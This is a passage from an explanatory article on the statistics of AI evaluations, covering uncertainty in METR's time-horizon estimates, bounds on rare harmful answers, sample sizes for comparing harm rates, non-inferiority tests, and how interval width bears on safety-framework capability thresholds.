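Accounting for failed human attempts moves the estimates in the opposite direction, raising horizons by 28% to 47% according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). METR ignores these attempts when it calculates a task's length, although a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that.

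All the estimates in the table fall within the published interval, though the lowest is at its edge. METR concludes that the choice of tasks, which the interval does cover, remains the largest source of uncertainty.

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not affect the growth rate, and the horizons span such a wide range that individual errors matter little. The horizon doubled 6.5 times between an early GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (320 minutes). If either estimate were wrong by a factor of two, the count would change by one doubling, or about 15%. Changing the tasks can have a larger effect. When METR expanded its task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

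### Equal ratios, unequal progress

On METR's chart, an increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes looks like the same progress as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the progress is equal, using METR's data for 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relationship between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all the models. The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. A model whose time horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose time horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

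The flexible curve predicted results on left-out families better than the straight line did on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimate fell outside METR's 95% interval. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the chart, but they warn that tasks longer than the current ones could produce another flat stretch or a steep one.

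They also found that repeated attempts add less information than METR's standard method assumes. If attempts were independent and succeeded at the rate the curve predicts for a task of that length, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Luettgau and colleagues saw the same pattern in their agent data. Repeating attempts at the same tasks is therefore a poor substitute for adding new tasks.

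### Two models on the same tasks

As with accuracies, two models' horizons can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap. Suppose model A has a horizon of 6 hours and model B has a horizon of 4 hours, and each interval extends by a factor of two in both directions. The intervals run from 3 to 12 hours and from 2 to 8 hours, so they overlap heavily.

On a logarithmic scale, each horizon has a standard error of ln 2 / 1.96 = 0.35, and the gap between them is ln 1.5 = 0.41. Both models attempted the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. For example, a resample with unusually hard four-hour tasks shortens both horizons. If the errors were independent, the gap would have a standard error of 0.50, and A's lead would be 0.8 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.42. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 0.16, and A's lead is 2.6 standard errors, with a p-value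 of 0.01.

METR runs its bootstrap separately for each model, so the published intervals can't be used to calculate a confidence interval for the ratio of two models' time horizons. An evaluator would need to run a paired bootstrap of that ratio.

METR came across a real example when it moved its tests to a different software platform and ran five models on both:

| Model | Horizon on the old platform | Horizon on the new platform | Significant difference in task scores |
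|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min (4.2 to 18.1) | 6.0 min (2.8 to 12.4) | Yes |
| o3 | 94 min (49 to 171) | 78 min (39 to 150) | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min (56 to 247) | 164 min (71 to 437) | No |

For GPT-4o and o3, the horizon intervals overlap over most of their length, but paired t-tests on the task scores found that both models did better on the old platform. The other models' scores showed no significant difference, even though Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed by more than o3's in relative terms. The t-tests treat tasks from the same family as independent, so the two positive results may be weaker than they look. Still, researchers should test the task scores to decide whether one model outperforms another, and use the horizons to describe the size of the gap. METR itself advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

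### The case against the chart

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on the chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. Extrapolating the chart to September 2026 gives the leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 177 times Google's estimate and 133 times OpenAI's, which implies an OpenAI estimate of about 12 minutes.

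None of METR's intervals comes close to covering a factor of 133, because resampling a set of tasks accounts only for other tasks of the same kind. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while work inside a company often lacks both qualities. The 26.7-hour figure is also a conversion from Epoch AI's capability index rather than a METR measurement, and it is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure.

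METR had already conceded much of this. In a note, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude, and that those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The author added that a given horizon does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI. METR does stand by its conclusion about how fast horizons are growing on software and research tasks.

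Naam's stronger point is about the growth rate, which a constant gap between METR's tasks and company work would not change. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. A few months of data from one company are not enough to overturn a trend over several years, but they are a reason not to assume that progress on tidy tasks carries over to messy ones.

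METR's newest suite addresses part of this criticism. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, the suite adds much longer tasks and open-ended ones that require judgment. In one of these tasks, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

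A result of zero is stronger evidence when there are more attempts. If the models had produced ten designs and none were useful, they could still have a 26% chance of producing a useful one each time. The same calculation applies to tests in which a model does nothing harmful.

### No harm in 520 trials

Suppose a model receives 520 prompts that could lead to a harmful answer, and it gives none. Its observed harm rate is 0%, but its true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

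(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model gives no harmful answers in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of harmful answers is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 520 trials, the limit is 3/520, or just under 0.6%, so the result is consistent with as many as 5,700 harmful answers in a million similar prompts. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a harmful answer, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000.

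If a few harmful answers do occur, the exact binomial distribution gives these one-sided limits:

| Harmful answers in 520 trials | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The rule of three requires independent trials. If an evaluator reaches 520 trials by running 52 prompts ten times each, and the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the test contains only 52 independent trials. The upper limit for new prompts is then 5.6%, nearly ten times the limit for 520 independent trials.

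It also assumes that the grader catches every harmful answer. A grader that catches 80% of them raises the limit from 0.57% to 0.72%.

The most serious problem is that test prompts are not a random sample of what attackers will try. An attacker can keep rewording a request until something works. Even if each attempt had only a 0.57% chance of success, someone who made 120 independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Bounding the average harm rate therefore does not limit what a determined person can obtain.

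### Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%

Comparing two small harm rates takes far more prompts than bounding one. Kaur (2026) calculated that showing a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power requires about 3,679 prompts per model. The number follows from the power formula for separate samples and a one-sided test, which uses 1.645 instead of 1.96:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 3,679

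A two-sided test would need about 4,670.

Kaur found that eight existing test suites have a power of 15% to 59% for this comparison. By the same formula, a power of 15% corresponds to about 220 prompts and 59% to about 2,090. A suite of 520 prompts has a power of 24%, so it would miss a real halving of the harm rate about three times out of four. It would miss a doubling from 0.5% to 1% just as often, which is more worrying for a release decision.

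Giving both models the same prompts helps if they tend to fail on the same ones. In the best case, the other model fails on every prompt that the safer model fails on, and the formula gives a sample size of only about 1,230 prompts. But the models would then differ on only about six prompts, which is too few for the normal approximation, and an exact test at that sample size would have about 73% power. If the models fail on unrelated prompts, pairing hardly helps.

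False alarms from the grader increase the number of prompts required. Suppose the grader wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless answers as harmful. The measured rates become about 1.5% and 1.0%. The difference between them is almost unchanged but noisier, so the required number of prompts rises from 3,679 to about 6,100. For rare harms, checking every flagged answer by hand may take less work than writing thousands of new prompts.

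### Who has to prove what

A developer may report "no significant difference" between the harm rates of a new model and its predecessor. As with accuracies, this is not evidence that the rates are equal, and a developer who tests less is more likely to get this reassuring result.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest increase in risk that would be acceptable. The null hypothesis is that the new model is worse than the old one by at least that margin. The new model passes only if the 95% upper limit for the increase is below the margin:

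observed increase + 1.645 × standard error < margin

Suppose the margin is 0.5 percentage points, and the observed harm rate is 1.0% for the old model and 1.2% for the new one. The results for three sizes of test, with separate samples, are as follows:

| Prompts per model | Harmful answers, old and new | Ordinary p-value | Upper limit for the increase | Passes the non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
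| 1,000 | 10 and 12 | 0.67 | 0.97 points | No |
| 10,000 | 100 and 120 | 0.18 | 0.44 points | Yes |
| 40,000 | 400 and 480 | 0.007 | 0.32 points | Yes |

With 1,000 prompts, the ordinary test finds no significant difference, although the new model's harm rate could be nearly twice the old one's. With 40,000 prompts, the new model is significantly worse, but the increase is acceptable under the chosen margin.

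An equivalence test also requires the lower limit to be within the margin, so it rules out a large change in either direction. The 90% interval for the two models on HellaSwag was an example of an equivalence test. For harm rates, a large improvement is welcome, so a non-inferiority test is usually the right choice.

If both models truly have a harm rate of 1%, passing with 80% power takes

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 4,900

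prompts per model. A margin of 0.1 points would take about 122,000. Evaluators will therefore be tempted to widen the margin until their test is large enough, which defeats its purpose. The margin should depend on how much harm the extra failures would do, and the evaluator should fix it before seeing the results.

Comparing each model only with its immediate predecessor can let small increases in harm accumulate. If each of five successive models is worse than the last by just under 0.5 percentage points, the harm rate can rise from 1% to almost 3.5% even though every comparison meets the standard. Comparing every model with the same reference model, or setting a fixed limit on the harm rate, prevents this.

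Non-inferiority tests can also be too easy to pass. If the prompts are so mild that every model refuses them, both rates will be zero and the upper limit for the increase will be tiny. It is useful to include an older model with known weaknesses as a check, because passing the test means little if it can't distinguish that model from the others.

### A trial with 153 novices

The trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* illustrates how little a nonsignificant result can rule out. It randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either language models or only the internet. Four of the 77 novices with language models (5.2%) completed the full series of tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%; p = 0.76).

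The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but with only nine complete successes its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models might have made success much less likely or almost three times as likely. The researchers also combined the results for the separate tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval is narrower than the first, but it still includes both a reduction and more than a doubling.

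If language models had no effect, ruling out a doubling of the 6.6% success rate with 80% power would take about 175 people in each group. That is more than twice the size of this trial, and laboratory trials are expensive, so evaluators often have to decide what to do when a trial can't rule out a dangerous effect.

### Uncertainty at a threshold

Developers' safety frameworks often require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. The reasoning behind non-inferiority tests applies here too. A developer can show that a model is below the threshold only if the whole interval, not just the estimate, is below it.

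Suppose a framework set its threshold at a time horizon of 16 hours. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, made with its original suite, was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the interval reached 20 hours 25 minutes, so METR could not have ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold. With the expanded suite, the interval ended at 12 hours 9 minutes, so METR could have ruled it out. For Opus 4.6, whose interval reached 66 hours, METR could not have ruled it out with either suite.

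In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that people who used the model in a trial on acquiring biological weapons scored 2.53 times as high as people who had only the internet (63% against 25%). Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable. The result was below that limit, but it would have been above it if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring them, although it had not concluded that the model had done so. This approach puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe.

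Naam notes that Anthropic expects soon to reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal evidence to assess how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, so the speed-up due to AI alone is likely to be somewhat lower.

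An interval from 1.3 to 3 includes 2, so it is not enough to show whether progress has doubled. Safeguards are therefore already due if they apply until someone rules out that a model has crossed the threshold, but not if they apply only once someone proves that it has. Outsiders cannot narrow the interval because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.
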